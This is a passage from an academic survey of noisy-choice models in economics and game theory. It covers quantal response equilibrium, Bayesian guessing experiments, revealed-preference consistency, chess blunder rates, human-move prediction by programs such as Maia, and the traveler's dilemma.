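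If each player has their own precision, the model can fit any pair of choice frequencies within this region. For example, if Row plays Up 60% of the time and Column plays Left 40% of the time, a precision of 0.14 for Row and 2.0 for Column reproduces both frequencies exactly. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's remedy of giving each player a separate precision therefore removes most of the model's predictive content in games with two actions per player.

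Some reasonable error models violate monotonicity, the rule that people choose better options more often. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and a person misjudges the first by about 10 points and the others by about 0.1. They will choose the worst option 42% of the time and the middle one almost never. Nested logit, which fixes the red-bus/blue-bus problem, also breaks the rule. A car that is slightly worse than either bus will still attract more commuters than either bus does individually. Goeree and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that plausible errors can have such effects, but they knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

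Adding the monotonicity condition to the original error model can also make it too strict. Velez and Brown (2019) show in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* that, once some player has three or more actions, there can be monotone behaviour that no such model produces. In their example, the second player has two actions. One gives both players 100, and the other gives the second player nothing and the first player 101, 102 or 104, depending on the first player's action. If the second player picks the former 99% of the time, the first player's three actions have expected payoffs of 100.01, 100.02 and 100.04. It would be unsurprising if the first player took them 3%, 35% and 62% of the time, respectively. Softmax would need a precision of 246 to match the ratio of the first two frequencies and 29 to match the ratio of the last two.

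Haile and colleagues therefore recommend testing how behaviour changes between games, on the assumption that the errors follow the same distribution in each. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum developed such a test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019), without assuming softmax or any other particular distribution. If *u* and *p* are a player's expected payoffs and choice frequencies in one game, and *u*′ and *p*′ are those in another, the simplest form of their condition is

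$$\sum_a (u'_a - u_a)(p'_a - p_a) \ge 0$$

In other words, choices must on average move towards the actions whose payoffs have risen. This holds because the average of the highest perceived payoff is a convex function of the true payoffs, and its slope with respect to each action's payoff is the probability of choosing that action. Convexity also implies similar inequalities for chains of three or more games.

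In Ochs's data, given how often Column played Left, Up was worth 0.83 more to Row than Down in rounds 1 to 16, but only 0.51 more in rounds 33 to 48. Yet Row played Up more often in the later rounds, so, sampling error aside, no fixed distribution of errors can explain Row's play in both periods. Row may have become more careful with practice, but that would mean the distribution of errors changed.

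In an experiment with a series of matching-pennies games, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum rejected quantal response equilibrium in the pooled data, but they couldn't reject noisy responses of this kind for over half of the individual players. Differences in how noisy people are can't by themselves explain the pooled rejection, because if everyone faces the same expected payoffs and satisfies the inequalities, the average of their choices satisfies them too. So some players probably did violate the theory. For the others, the failure to reject is weak support, because each person provides far less data than the whole group, so a violation is harder to detect.

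### Whether precision carries over when the stakes change

A model with a fixed precision would be especially useful if researchers could estimate the precision in one game and use it to predict play in another. According to Haile and colleagues, studies typically estimate a new precision for each set of payoffs instead.

Studies that used a fixed distribution of errors have had mostly discouraging results. Capra, Goeree and colleagues successfully used a single distribution to explain how behaviour changed across versions of the traveler's dilemma. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution in auctions and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed precision predicted poorly across the games they analysed. Like Cason and Reynolds, they suggested that the required noise varies with the size of the payoffs. Other studies found that it varies with experience,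 as it does in Ochs's experiment.

With a constant precision of 1, multiplying every payoff in the lopsided game by ten would reduce the probability of Up from 89% to 61% and of Left from 31% to 10%. But Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred, and people's choices didn't become less variable.

They suggest a different rule for such cases, in which errors multiply payoffs instead of adding to them:

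$$P(a) = \frac{u_a^{1/\mu}}{\sum_b u_b^{1/\mu}}$$

Here μ measures the amount of noise, and all payoffs must be positive. This is Luce's rule with a power of the payoff as the weight. With an exponent 1/μ of 9.5, a person chooses 10 over 9 about 73% of the time, and 100 over 90 equally often. Adding a constant to both payoffs causes the opposite problem. The same person would choose almost at random between 1,010 and 1,009, whereas softmax would still predict 73% for the larger payoff. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey used the power rule for their auction data.

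For now, a precision estimated at one level of stakes is a poor predictor of precision at another. The fitted value describes how people played a particular game with a given amount of practice.

### Estimating precision

Researchers usually estimate precision by finding the value that makes the observed choices most likely. They compute the equilibrium for many values and compare each equilibrium with the data.

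The guess-and-correct method that worked for the lopsided game does not always work. At a precision of 2, it eventually jumps between 60% and nearly 100% for Up and never reaches the equilibrium of 86%. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* recommends a *predictor-corrector* method instead. It starts from a known solution, such as the random policy at a precision of zero, takes a small step along the curve of equilibria, and corrects the result before taking the next step. Bland and Turocy explain how to find the best-fitting point on the curve with almost no extra computation. In large games, calculating expected payoffs takes most of the computing time.

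Many researchers have avoided this work by calculating the expected payoff of each action from the observed frequencies of the other players' choices, then fitting an ordinary softmax to each player. If the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, they expect each other to choose with the frequencies observed, so this shortcut gives the right answer with enough data.

The shortcut can give a very different estimate of precision from fitting the equilibrium. In the last four rounds of Ochs's experiment, fitting the equilibrium gives an infinite precision, which is Nash play, while the shortcut gives a precision of zero, which is random play. Row played Up 45.5% of the time, so Left was the better action for Column, but Column played it only 28.5% of the time. Given Column's choices, Up was the better action for Row. Each player therefore chose their worse action more often than not,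 so under the shortcut no positive precision fits better than random play. The observed frequencies are nevertheless fairly close to the Nash equilibrium.

Bland and Turocy show that the shortcut chooses the precision at which softmax players would earn the same total payoff as the real players, provided the real players earned more than the random policy would. This is the maximum-entropy model of a single decision-maker, applied to all players at once. It measures how well people responded to each other but does not require their policies to form an equilibrium. In *Application*, a chapter on estimating these models, Bland stops using the shortcut he had used in an earlier paper, because it may fit the data to a very different curve from the one that contains the equilibria.

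Bland and Turocy also advise keeping the estimated behaviour separate from the estimated precision. When both methods give the same choice probabilities, they generally still give different precisions, because they measure the stakes differently. Two studies may therefore report different precisions for the same estimated behaviour.

In games with several equilibria, as in the concert example, the best-fitting equilibrium may not lie on the curve that starts from the random policy. Bland (2026) proposes a simulation-based method that can handle such games in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*.

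### Noise in beliefs and perception

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people have correct beliefs about what the others will do but choose imprecisely. One could instead assume that people have noisy beliefs and choose the best action given those beliefs.

Suppose each player in the lopsided game remembers five of the other's past moves, drawn at random, and plays the best response to them. Row plays Up if at least one of the five was Left, because Up is the best response whenever Column plays Left more than 10% of the time. Column plays Left if at most two of the five were Up. These rules are consistent when Row plays Up 67% of the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time. Both numbers are above their Nash values, as in a quantal response equilibrium, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the noise is in the players' choices or in their beliefs about each other.

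Noisy beliefs and softmax choice differ in other predictions. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change anyone's best response to a given belief, so the noisy-belief model still predicts 67% and 20%, which fits the evidence on stakes better than softmax with constant precision does. But someone with noisy beliefs would never take an action that is worse whatever the others do, such as passing at the last move of the centipede game, while softmax players regularly do so when the loss is small.

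Friedman and Ward recorded people's actions, asked them for their beliefs, and found randomness in both. They also found systematic violations of the axioms they had proposed for noisy actions and beliefs. These violations seemed to come from players valuing money nonlinearly and thinking more or less carefully depending on their role in the game. If so, allowing for noisy beliefs improves the model, but noise still doesn't explain all of people's errors.

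Frydman and Nunnari place the noise earlier still, in how people perceive the game's payoffs. In their model of coordination, perception adapts to the payoffs people expect, so people distinguish payoffs more finely when the range is narrow. A one-point difference may then affect choices a lot in one experiment and very little in another, which would help explain why a precision estimated in one experiment doesn't carry over to another.

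Goeree and Louis do not specify the noise. Their *M equilibrium* requires only that people more often choose the actions they believe are better, and that they rank the actions correctly. Their beliefs may otherwise be wrong. In the lopsided game, Row may believe that Column plays Left 40% of the time when the truth is 20%, because Up is the better action in both cases.

For this game, the theory predicts the same region of choices as a regular quantal response equilibrium, with Up above 50% and Left between 10% and 50%. It has no precision parameter to estimate, and it also makes predictions about beliefs, which an experimenter can check by asking players about them. However, it predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single probability for each action. That is a disadvantage for anyone who needs an exact forecast, but the range shows how much of a fitted softmax model's prediction comes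 from monotonicity and how much from the formula.

### Correlated choices

In all these models, the players choose independently. A *correlated equilibrium* allows their choices to depend on each other through a shared signal. For instance, when two drivers meet at a crossroads, a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, and neither gains by disobeying it.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) adds noise to correlated equilibrium. An imaginary mediator recommends an action to each player. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating from the recommendation. Here, each player may gain by deviating, up to a limit called the *slack*. The model's prediction is the joint distribution of actions with the highest entropy within these limits, so each set of limits gives exactly one prediction. With no slack, the prediction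 is a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack it is the random policy.

Zhao and colleagues found that this model fitted the data much better than softmax equilibrium on the twelve games that people played in Selten and Chmura's experiment. It also did better in all 56 of Zhao and colleagues' three-player comparisons and, overall, on games between language models. Softmax equilibrium did better on games between people and language models that Zhao and colleagues had constructed so that the two sides' choices were independent.

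The new model's better fit to human play is hard to interpret because the model is so flexible. It has a separate slack for each action of each player, so a game with two players and two actions each has four adjustable numbers. The joint frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three independent numbers. Softmax equilibrium has one adjustable number, or two if each player has their own precision. A close fit to a single game is therefore weak evidence for the new model, as it is for models with the free choice of errors that Haile and colleagues criticised. A stronger test would estimate the slacks from some games and use them to predict play in others.

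The correlation is also hard to interpret when people choose simultaneously and can't communicate. It could come from pooling data from different groups. If Row and Column usually play Up and Left in one group and Down and Right in another, the combined choices are correlated even if everyone chose independently.

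## How close people come when the best choice is known

Researchers can avoid the question of what counts as optimal against other players by studying tasks whose solution they can calculate in advance. These include guessing which source a random sample came from and playing chess endgames with few pieces, since computers have worked out the right moves in all such endgames. Spending a budget is harder to judge because the best purchase depends on the buyer's tastes, but researchers can still check whether any consistent set of tastes could explain someone's purchases.

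### Guessing the cage

In a 1995 experiment by the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, students in California saw six balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and had to say which cage they came from. Two thirds of the balls in cage A were marked N, compared with half of those in cage B. The experimenters picked the cage at random, with a probability of 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 for A, and told the students these odds. They put each ball back before drawing the next. Some students could win $10 for being right in one randomly selected trial, while others were paid nothing for being right. The students got no feedback on their answers during the experiment.

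The best guess follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the starting odds with how well the sample fits each cage. Suppose A had a probability of 1/3 and four of the six balls carry an N. This is exactly the mixture in cage A, which produces such a sample 33% of the time, while cage B produces it 23% of the time. But the experimenters were twice as likely to use B, so

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{\tfrac13 \times 0.329}{\tfrac13 \times 0.329 + \tfrac23 \times 0.234} = 0.41$$

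The best guess is B, even though the sample looks like A.

*Who is More Bayesian* reanalyses these data using *decision efficiency*, which is a person's probability of guessing right divided by the same probability for someone who always follows Bayes' rule. The paid students averaged 93.5% and the unpaid ones 92.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These numbers need a baseline, because even Bayes' rule finds the right cage only 70% of the time. The table compares the students with some simple strategies, assuming that the three starting odds are equally common:

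| Strategy | Probability of being right | Decision efficiency | Share of payoff gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 50.0% | 72% | 0% |
| Use only the starting odds | 61.1% | 88% | 56% |
| Unpaid students | 64.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
| Paid students | 65.3% | 93.5% | 77% |
| Use only the balls | 66.8% | 96% | 85% |
| Follow Bayes' rule | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing already has an efficiency of 72%, so the students closed about three quarters of the gap between random and optimal choice. But someone who completely ignored the starting odds would have done better than the average student, so high efficiency in this task is poor evidence that people combine the two kinds of information as Bayes' rule requires.

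El-Gamal and Grether modelled the students' mistakes with a fixed error rate. In their model, a student has a cutoff for each set of starting odds and picks A if the number of N balls is above it. For most students, no cutoffs reproduced every choice, so El-Gamal and Grether assumed that students sometimes guess instead. In the best fit, students use the cutoffs that follow from Bayes' rule but guess in 38% of trials. They therefore pick the less likely cage 19% of the time, however clear the evidence.

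*Who is More Bayesian* fits a softmax model to the same choices. A student first forms an estimate *q* of the probability that the cage was A, perhaps giving the balls or the starting odds too much weight. If a right guess is worth 1, the student then picks A with probability

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2q-1)}}$$

The best-fitting precision β is 2.6. With even starting odds, the two models predict the following mistakes:

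| N balls out of six | True probability of A | Drop in the chance of being right after picking B | Pick B, fixed rate | Pick B, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 17 points | 19% | 26% |
| 5 | 74% | 47 points | 19% | 10% |
| 6 | 85% | 70 points | 19% | 7% |

The softmax model fits the students' choices much better than a model in which people guess at a fixed rate. Both models have four adjustable numbers, but the softmax model's log-likelihood is 179 higher. The fixed-rate model also underpredicts the students' payoffs. Someone who guesses 38% of the time and otherwise chooses optimally closes 62% of the payoff gap between random and optimal play. The students closed about 75%, because their mistakes were more common when the evidence was nearly balanced and less was at stake.

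The fitted softmax model gives the balls about 1.3 times as much weight as the starting odds. Psychologists call this bias the *representativeness heuristic*, in which people judge how likely a source is by how much the sample resembles it. The bias is statistically clear, but a student with these weights who chose without noise would still pick the same cage as Bayes' rule for every possible sample and all three starting odds.

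A simpler softmax model assumes that students calculate the probabilities correctly and adjusts only precision. It fits slightly worse than the full softmax model but far better than the fixed-rate model, so the form of the errors matters much more than the bias for predicting these choices. Whether the bias appears also depends on the assumed form of the errors. In a model where noise affects only the students' calculation of the odds, the estimated weights for the balls and the starting odds do not differ significantly, although this model fits worse than softmax.

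Students differed widely around these averages. *Who is More Bayesian* sorts them into three groups using two statistical methods. The best group's efficiency is 97.5% by the first method and 94.7% by the second. The worst group's is 87% by the first, about what a student would get by ignoring the balls, and 82% by the second. An efficiency of 82% is only 37% of the way from the random payoff to the optimal one.

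In a later experiment, El-Gamal and Grether had 79 students in Wisconsin do the same task and a variant with seven balls and different cages. With seven balls, no sample could exactly match either cage, which made it harder to judge by resemblance. The students had an average efficiency of 96.5%, although they agreed with Bayes' rule only 81.9% of the time. Most of their mistakes came when the two cages were almost equally likely, so the students lost little by them. A random guesser would agree with Bayes' rule half the time and have an efficiency of at most about 75%. The students therefore closed at least 86% of the gap in efficiency between random guessing and Bayes' rule, but only 64% of the gap in agreement.

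### Consistency in spending

When people spend money, a modeller usually doesn't know what they want, so can't compare their choices with a known best one. Economists instead ask the weaker question of whether there is any payoff function that those choices would maximise.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested this with 1,182 Dutch adults, who each made 25 choices online. In each choice, a person divided points between accounts X and Y by clicking on a line on the screen. The slope of the line set how many points in one account the person had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and one of the two accounts, each with equal probability, and paid the person €0.25 for every point in that account. A cautious person who always puts the same amount in both accounts and a gambler who always puts everything in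 the account that can hold more points can both be perfectly consistent.

Suppose the first line allows up to 100 points in X or up to 50 in Y, and the second allows up to 50 in X or up to 100 in Y. Ann takes 20 in X and 40 in Y on the first line, then 40 in X and 20 in Y on the second. On each line, she turned down the division she chose on the other, although it would have used only 80% of her budget. If she prefers more points to fewer, no payoff function fits both choices. She could also have done better on the first line by taking 40 in X and 30 in Y, which would give her 40 or 30 points instead of 20 or 40.

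The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* requires that a person's choices contain no such contradictions, including longer chains of them. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy it exactly when some payoff function can explain them. Since one careless click can violate the axiom, Choi and colleagues use a score called the *critical cost efficiency index*, which measures how serious the violations are. An option counts as rejected only if it would have cost at most a fraction *e* of the person's budget. The score is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which all contradictions disappear. Ann scores 0.8, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

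Here too, the random baseline is well above zero, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed judging consistency tests by how often people who chose at random would fail them. Someone who clicks at random once on each of Ann's two lines contradicts themselves with probability 1/9 and scores 0.98 on average. If they face each line 12 times, they contradict themselves 98% of the time, and their average score falls to 0.67. A score of 0.9 is therefore below the random average after two choices but well above it after 24. Choi and colleagues report that the 25 choices in their experiment covered a wide enough range of lines to give a powerful test.

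Scores varied markedly between people. Those who were younger, had higher incomes or had more education were more consistent. When the person mainly responsible for a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, even after adjusting for income, education and occupation. This link would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only luck in the experiment.

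Consistency is still a much weaker requirement than choosing well. Someone who always puts everything in account X has a perfect score, because their choices maximise the number of points in X. But both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so on Ann's second line this person takes an even chance of 50 points when they could have taken an even chance of 100. Choi and colleagues also note that people may use a simple rule because the task is complicated, and that their choices can then be consistent without revealing what they prefer.

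Inconsistent choices can come from random slips, such as miscalculating or clicking on the wrong point, but also from following a rule of thumb that contradicts itself or judging outcomes against a reference point that changes during the experiment. The score measures how far someone's choices are from maximising any fixed payoff function. It doesn't identify the kind of error responsible, which a model of noisy choice also has to explain.

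### Solved chess endgames

Chess endgames have a clear best result, and millions of people have played them outside the laboratory. For every position with six or fewer pieces, computers have worked backwards from the end of the game to find whether the player to move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly. The resulting table gives the value of any move.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, 2016) used such a table to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by the world's strongest players, whom they call grandmasters, in international tournaments. They counted a move as a *blunder* if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, since no move there can make the result worse.

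The *blunder potential* of a position is a measure of its danger, defined as the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves would throw away a win, the blunder potential is 0.75. Someone who moved at random would blunder at this rate, so every position has its own random baseline.

A simple rule roughly reproduces how often people blunder. It makes each sound move *c* times as likely as each blunder. If *r* is the blunder potential, then

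$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{r}{r + c\,(1-r)}$$

The best-fitting *c* is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the grandmasters, which gives these blunder rates:

| Random mover | Amateurs | Grandmasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

At a blunder potential of 0.5, amateurs avoid 88% of the blunders that a random mover would make, and grandmasters avoid 98%. At 0.9, these figures fall to 58% and 91%. Both groups are closer to perfect play than to random play, but amateurs are only slightly closer in the most dangerous positions.

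The rule is equivalent to softmax with a payoff of 1 for a sound move and 0 for a blunder. Its precision is the natural logarithm of *c*, or 2.7 for amateurs and 4.6 for grandmasters. Unlike most softmax models of games, it doesn't distinguish between a blunder that turns a win into a draw and one that turns it into a loss. A fixed error rate would make the frequency of blunders proportional to the blunder potential. If it matched the amateurs' 6.3% at a potential of 0.5, it would predict 11% at 0.9, where the fitted rule gives 38%. As with the bingo cages, a fixed rate doesn't capture how the frequency of mistakes changes with the situation.

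As in the cooking game, comparing people with random play makes them look somewhat better than they are, because random play includes moves that even a beginner would usually reject, such as giving away the queen for nothing.

### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues found that whether a chess player blunders depends more on the position than on the player's skill, as measured by rating. A player rated 600 points above their opponent can expect to score about 97% of the available points. Yet among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the weakest blundered less often than the strongest when the strongest faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Grandmasters rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

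To compare the factors directly, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using a sample in which half of the decisions were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 73% of the time when it was given only the blunder potential, 55% when given only the two players' ratings, and 53% when given only the player's remaining time. Adding ratings and time to a fuller description of the position didn't improve its predictions.

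Skill still matters. When Anderson and colleagues compared decisions in the same position, predictions based only on a player's rating were correct 62% of the time. Small differences in blunder rate also add up over a game. A player who blunders on 1% of moves gets through 40 moves without a blunder 67% of the time, compared with 30% for a player who blunders on 3%.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues considered whether these players were taking a deliberate risk, but in their examples the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained them nothing. If greater skill only meant higher precision, the blunder rate would fall with rating in every position. One possible explanation is that experienced players share a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions. That would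 be a systematic error, and adjusting the precision of a model with random errors can't capture it.

In games where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate hardly changed until about ten seconds were left, then rose steeply in the last few seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, probably because they thought longer when they were unsure. This complicates the idea that precision grows with the time spent on a decision.

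The table of solved positions also assumes a perfect opponent. Two moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, even if one sets a trap that most opponents fall into. Anderson and colleagues count both as sound, so their measure misses some of the skill that wins games between people.

### Predicting moves in full games

For most chess positions, nobody knows the perfect move. But chess programs, called engines, now play far better than any human, so researchers can measure how often people choose the engine's move. Matching the engine is a stricter test than avoiding blunders, because a position can have several good moves and the engine picks only one.

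McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well chess engines predict the moves in Lichess games between players rated from 1100 to 1999. They skipped the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The usual way to make an engine play at a human level is to limit how many moves it looks ahead. If people were just optimisers who look only a few moves ahead, an engine limited in this way should predict weak players' moves better than the full engine does.

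McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each with a different limit on how far it looked ahead. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, even weak players whom they would easily beat. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched human moves more often than Stockfish, but about equally often at every skill level. Weak players make more mistakes than strong ones, but apparently not the same mistakes as an engine that looks only a few moves ahead.

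McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a program called Maia on human games to predict the move a person would play rather than find the best move. Maia predicted human moves much better than either engine. They trained nine versions, each on a different band of player ratings, and each version predicted best for players rated near its band.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced a successor, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess:

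| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Random legal move | about 5% |
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, trained on sequences of human moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The random baseline uses Monroe and colleagues' estimate of about 20 legal moves per position. Even a perfect model of a group of players couldn't reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. A score of 57% may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

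How close people come to the best choice depends on the measure. With 20 legal moves, people are nearer to an engine than to random play by squared distance only if they choose the engine's move more than 52.5% of the time. Maia correctly predicted people's moves less often than that on the Lichess positions, and engines predict them much less well than Maia does, so by this measure ordinary players are probably nearer to random play. But in solved endgames, amateurs avoid most of the blunders that a random mover would make. Both results can be true because squared distance counts a move as a miss even if it is just as good as the engine's.

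Maia-3 also became substantially better at predicting moves when Monroe and colleagues gave it the previous seven positions as well as the current one. An optimal player would have almost no use for the earlier positions, because the best move depends only on the current position, apart from a few rules such as those on castling and repeated positions. But people follow plans, and their earlier moves give clues to those plans. In the cooking game, Laidlaw and Dragan could also predict players better by learning from their earlier actions.

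Engine evaluations make the moves of the very best players easier to predict. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely to a smaller version of Maia-3. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast Lichess games by players rated above 3000. The improvement was especially large when Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, which suggests that these players calculate the consequences of moves and don't just choose what looks natural.

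Computers playing under human names could produce the same result, since an engine's evaluations help predict an engine's moves. This is a serious concern because computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least three quarters of the original data above 3000. Carlson excluded these accounts, but some undetected cheats may remain. The gain was still widespread, with predictions improving for 91% of the 105 remaining players in this group.

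Below 2800, the gains in log loss were under 1%. This is only weak evidence that engine evaluations are less useful for predicting ordinary players, because Carlson didn't supply evaluations for most games at those levels.

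## How close people come to equilibrium in games

While a move that preserves a win in a chess endgame does so against any opponent, the best action in most games depends on what the other player does, so economists usually compare people with the Nash equilibrium. For a long time they used small, selective sets of games, which made it hard to tell whether the theory's successes and failures were typical. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 2,416 games with randomly generated payoffs.

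### Games that nobody has seen before

In each game, two players each choose between two options without knowing the other's choice. Zhu and colleagues recruited 4,900 Americans online, of whom 4,673 finished, and recorded 93,460 decisions, or about 39 per game. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new opponent, for $2 and a bonus of up to 50 cents. They saw no results until the end, so the data show how people play a game for the first time.

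Here is one of the games, with Row's payoff first and Column's second:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

Row plays B in every Nash equilibrium. If there is any chance that Row plays A, Column strictly prefers C, and against C, Row gets 34 from B but only 17 from A.

This argument requires Row to look at the game from Column's side, which many people may not do. *Level-k reasoning* classifies players by how many steps of such reasoning they take. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and plays the best response, a level-2 player does the same against level 1, and so on. For a level-1 Row, A is worth 23.5 on average and B 24.5, so there is little reason to prefer either. A level-2 Row expects Column to play C, which makes the difference between A and B 17 points.

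Without noise, the level-1 and level-2 players would both choose B. If they choose by softmax with a precision of 0.2 per point, the level-1 player chooses B 55% of the time, and the level-2 player, who expects an equally noisy level-1 opponent, chooses it 88% of the time.

### How much of the predictable behaviour equilibrium captures

Zhu and colleagues compared models by their *completeness*, which measures how far a model gets from random guessing to the best available prediction:

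$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{accuracy of the random policy}}{\text{accuracy of the best predictor} - \text{accuracy of the random policy}}$$

Their best predictor was a neural network that used a game's payoffs to estimate the share of people who would choose each option. They trained it on some of the games and tested it on others.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
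| Random policy | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1 with softmax noise | 82% |
| Level 2 with softmax noise and a separate belief about the opponent's noise | 86% |
| Level 1 with a precision that varies between games | 91% |
| Level 2 with both precisions varying between games | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with everything varying between games | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

(All the models between equilibrium and the network also include risk aversion, a preference for a safe payoff over a gamble with the same average.)

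The network is a demanding benchmark because it leaves a better model of the average player little room to improve on it. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Zhu and colleagues report that the network's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.0073. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of roughly 0.004, because the observed shares come from only about 39 decisions per game and are therefore imprecise.

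The 22% for equilibrium, however, overstates how well it predicts people's choices. The other models' completeness is an average over two measures of accuracy, squared error and R². According to the preprint, where equilibrium scores 24%, its figure is based on R² alone. Equilibrium's squared error was 0.1625, worse than the 0.0875 for a coin toss, and its completeness by that measure would be −94%.

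A simplified case shows how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose that in every game 80% of people choose one option and 20% the other, and that a theory always predicts 100% for one of them. Its squared error is 0.04 when it predicts the majority's option and 0.64 when it predicts the other. A coin toss, which predicts 50% for each option, always has an error of 0.09, so the theory has to predict the majority's option in about 92% of games to match it. If it does so in 80% of games, its error averages 0.16, although its predictions and people's choices are clearly correlated.

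Equilibrium helps predict what people will do, but its predictions are far too confident. By squared distance, people in these games were on average closer to the random policy than to equilibrium. They still didn't choose at random, because the random policy's error of 0.0875 corresponds to a typical split of about 80 to 20. Some games also have several equilibria, which probably adds to the error when the theory doesn't determine which one people will play.

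How close people appear to come to equilibrium also depends on which games are studied. Zhu and colleagues left out games in which every equilibrium requires players to randomise, such as matching pennies. They also included relatively more games in which neither player has an option that is best whatever the other does. Equilibrium would probably have predicted people's choices better if more of the games had offered at least one player such an option.

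### Noise matters more than the number of steps

Most of the improvement over equilibrium comes from adding noise. In the preprint's comparison of models with the same kind of noise and risk aversion, level 1 has a completeness of 82%, levels 2 and 3 have 79%, and quantal response equilibrium, in which players correctly anticipate each other's noise, has 78%. A model that allows for errors can therefore predict first moves about equally well with almost any depth of reasoning.

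Models also predict play better when they allow people to be wrong about each other's errors. When Zhu and colleagues let players in the level-2 model expect their opponents' precision to differ from their own, completeness rose from 79% to 86%. In the version that reaches 96%, players' own precision averages 9.3, while the precision they expect of others averages only 1.1. They act as if others were much more careless than themselves, which can't be true of everyone.

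Letting precision depend on the game raises the figure from 86% to 96%. A network predicts a precision for each game from its payoffs, and the softmax formula uses that precision. This supports softmax less than it seems to, because with two options and a freely chosen precision, softmax can match any split that favours the better option. But the network predicted the precision for games whose results it was not trained on. Its success shows that people are more careful in some games than in others, and that the payoffs largely determine which.

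To find out what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that are associated with low precision. People chose more precisely when an equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff in the game. They chose less precisely when reaching equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when the payoffs varied more, and when each option was better in one column and worse in the other. In the game above, B gives 17 points more than A if Column plays C but 15 fewer if Column plays D, so the comparison is difficult even though the averages are easy to calculate.

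Together, these features explain about a third of the variation in the fitted precision. In a second experiment, 1,008 new people played 500 new games and said how sure they were that they had chosen well. People took longer and were less sure in games that scored as harder on the index. Both correlations are modest (0.23 and 0.24), but they support the view that the index captures difficulty, because neither response time nor confidence was used to build it.

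This is further evidence that a precision estimated in one game doesn't carry over well to another. The stakes were similar throughout, the players came from the same population, and nobody had practiced, yet a model with a single precision still couldn't predict a good part of what the network could.

### The traveler's dilemma

The random collection shows how well equilibrium predicts play on average, but it can fail badly in particular games. One of the clearest examples is the *traveler's dilemma*, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' luggage, which contained identical antiques. It asks each traveller separately to make a claim and pays both the lower of the two amounts. It also takes a penalty from the traveller who claimed more and gives it to the one who claimed less.

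In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) gave 50 students a version in which claims could be any whole number of cents from 180 to 300. If both travellers claim 300, either could do better by claiming 299, since she would lose a cent but gain the reward. So nobody should claim 300. The same argument then rules out 299, and so on down to 180. Both travellers claiming 180 is the only Nash equilibrium for any penalty above one cent.

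The students played the game once with a penalty of 180 and once with a penalty of 5, with other games in between. Close to 80% made the equilibrium claim when the penalty was high, and roughly the same share claimed 300, at the opposite end of the range, when it was low.

Level-1 reasoning predicts both results. Suppose the other traveller claims at random. Raising one's own claim from *x* to *x* + 1 then changes the expected payoff by

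$$\frac{300 - x - 2R}{121}$$

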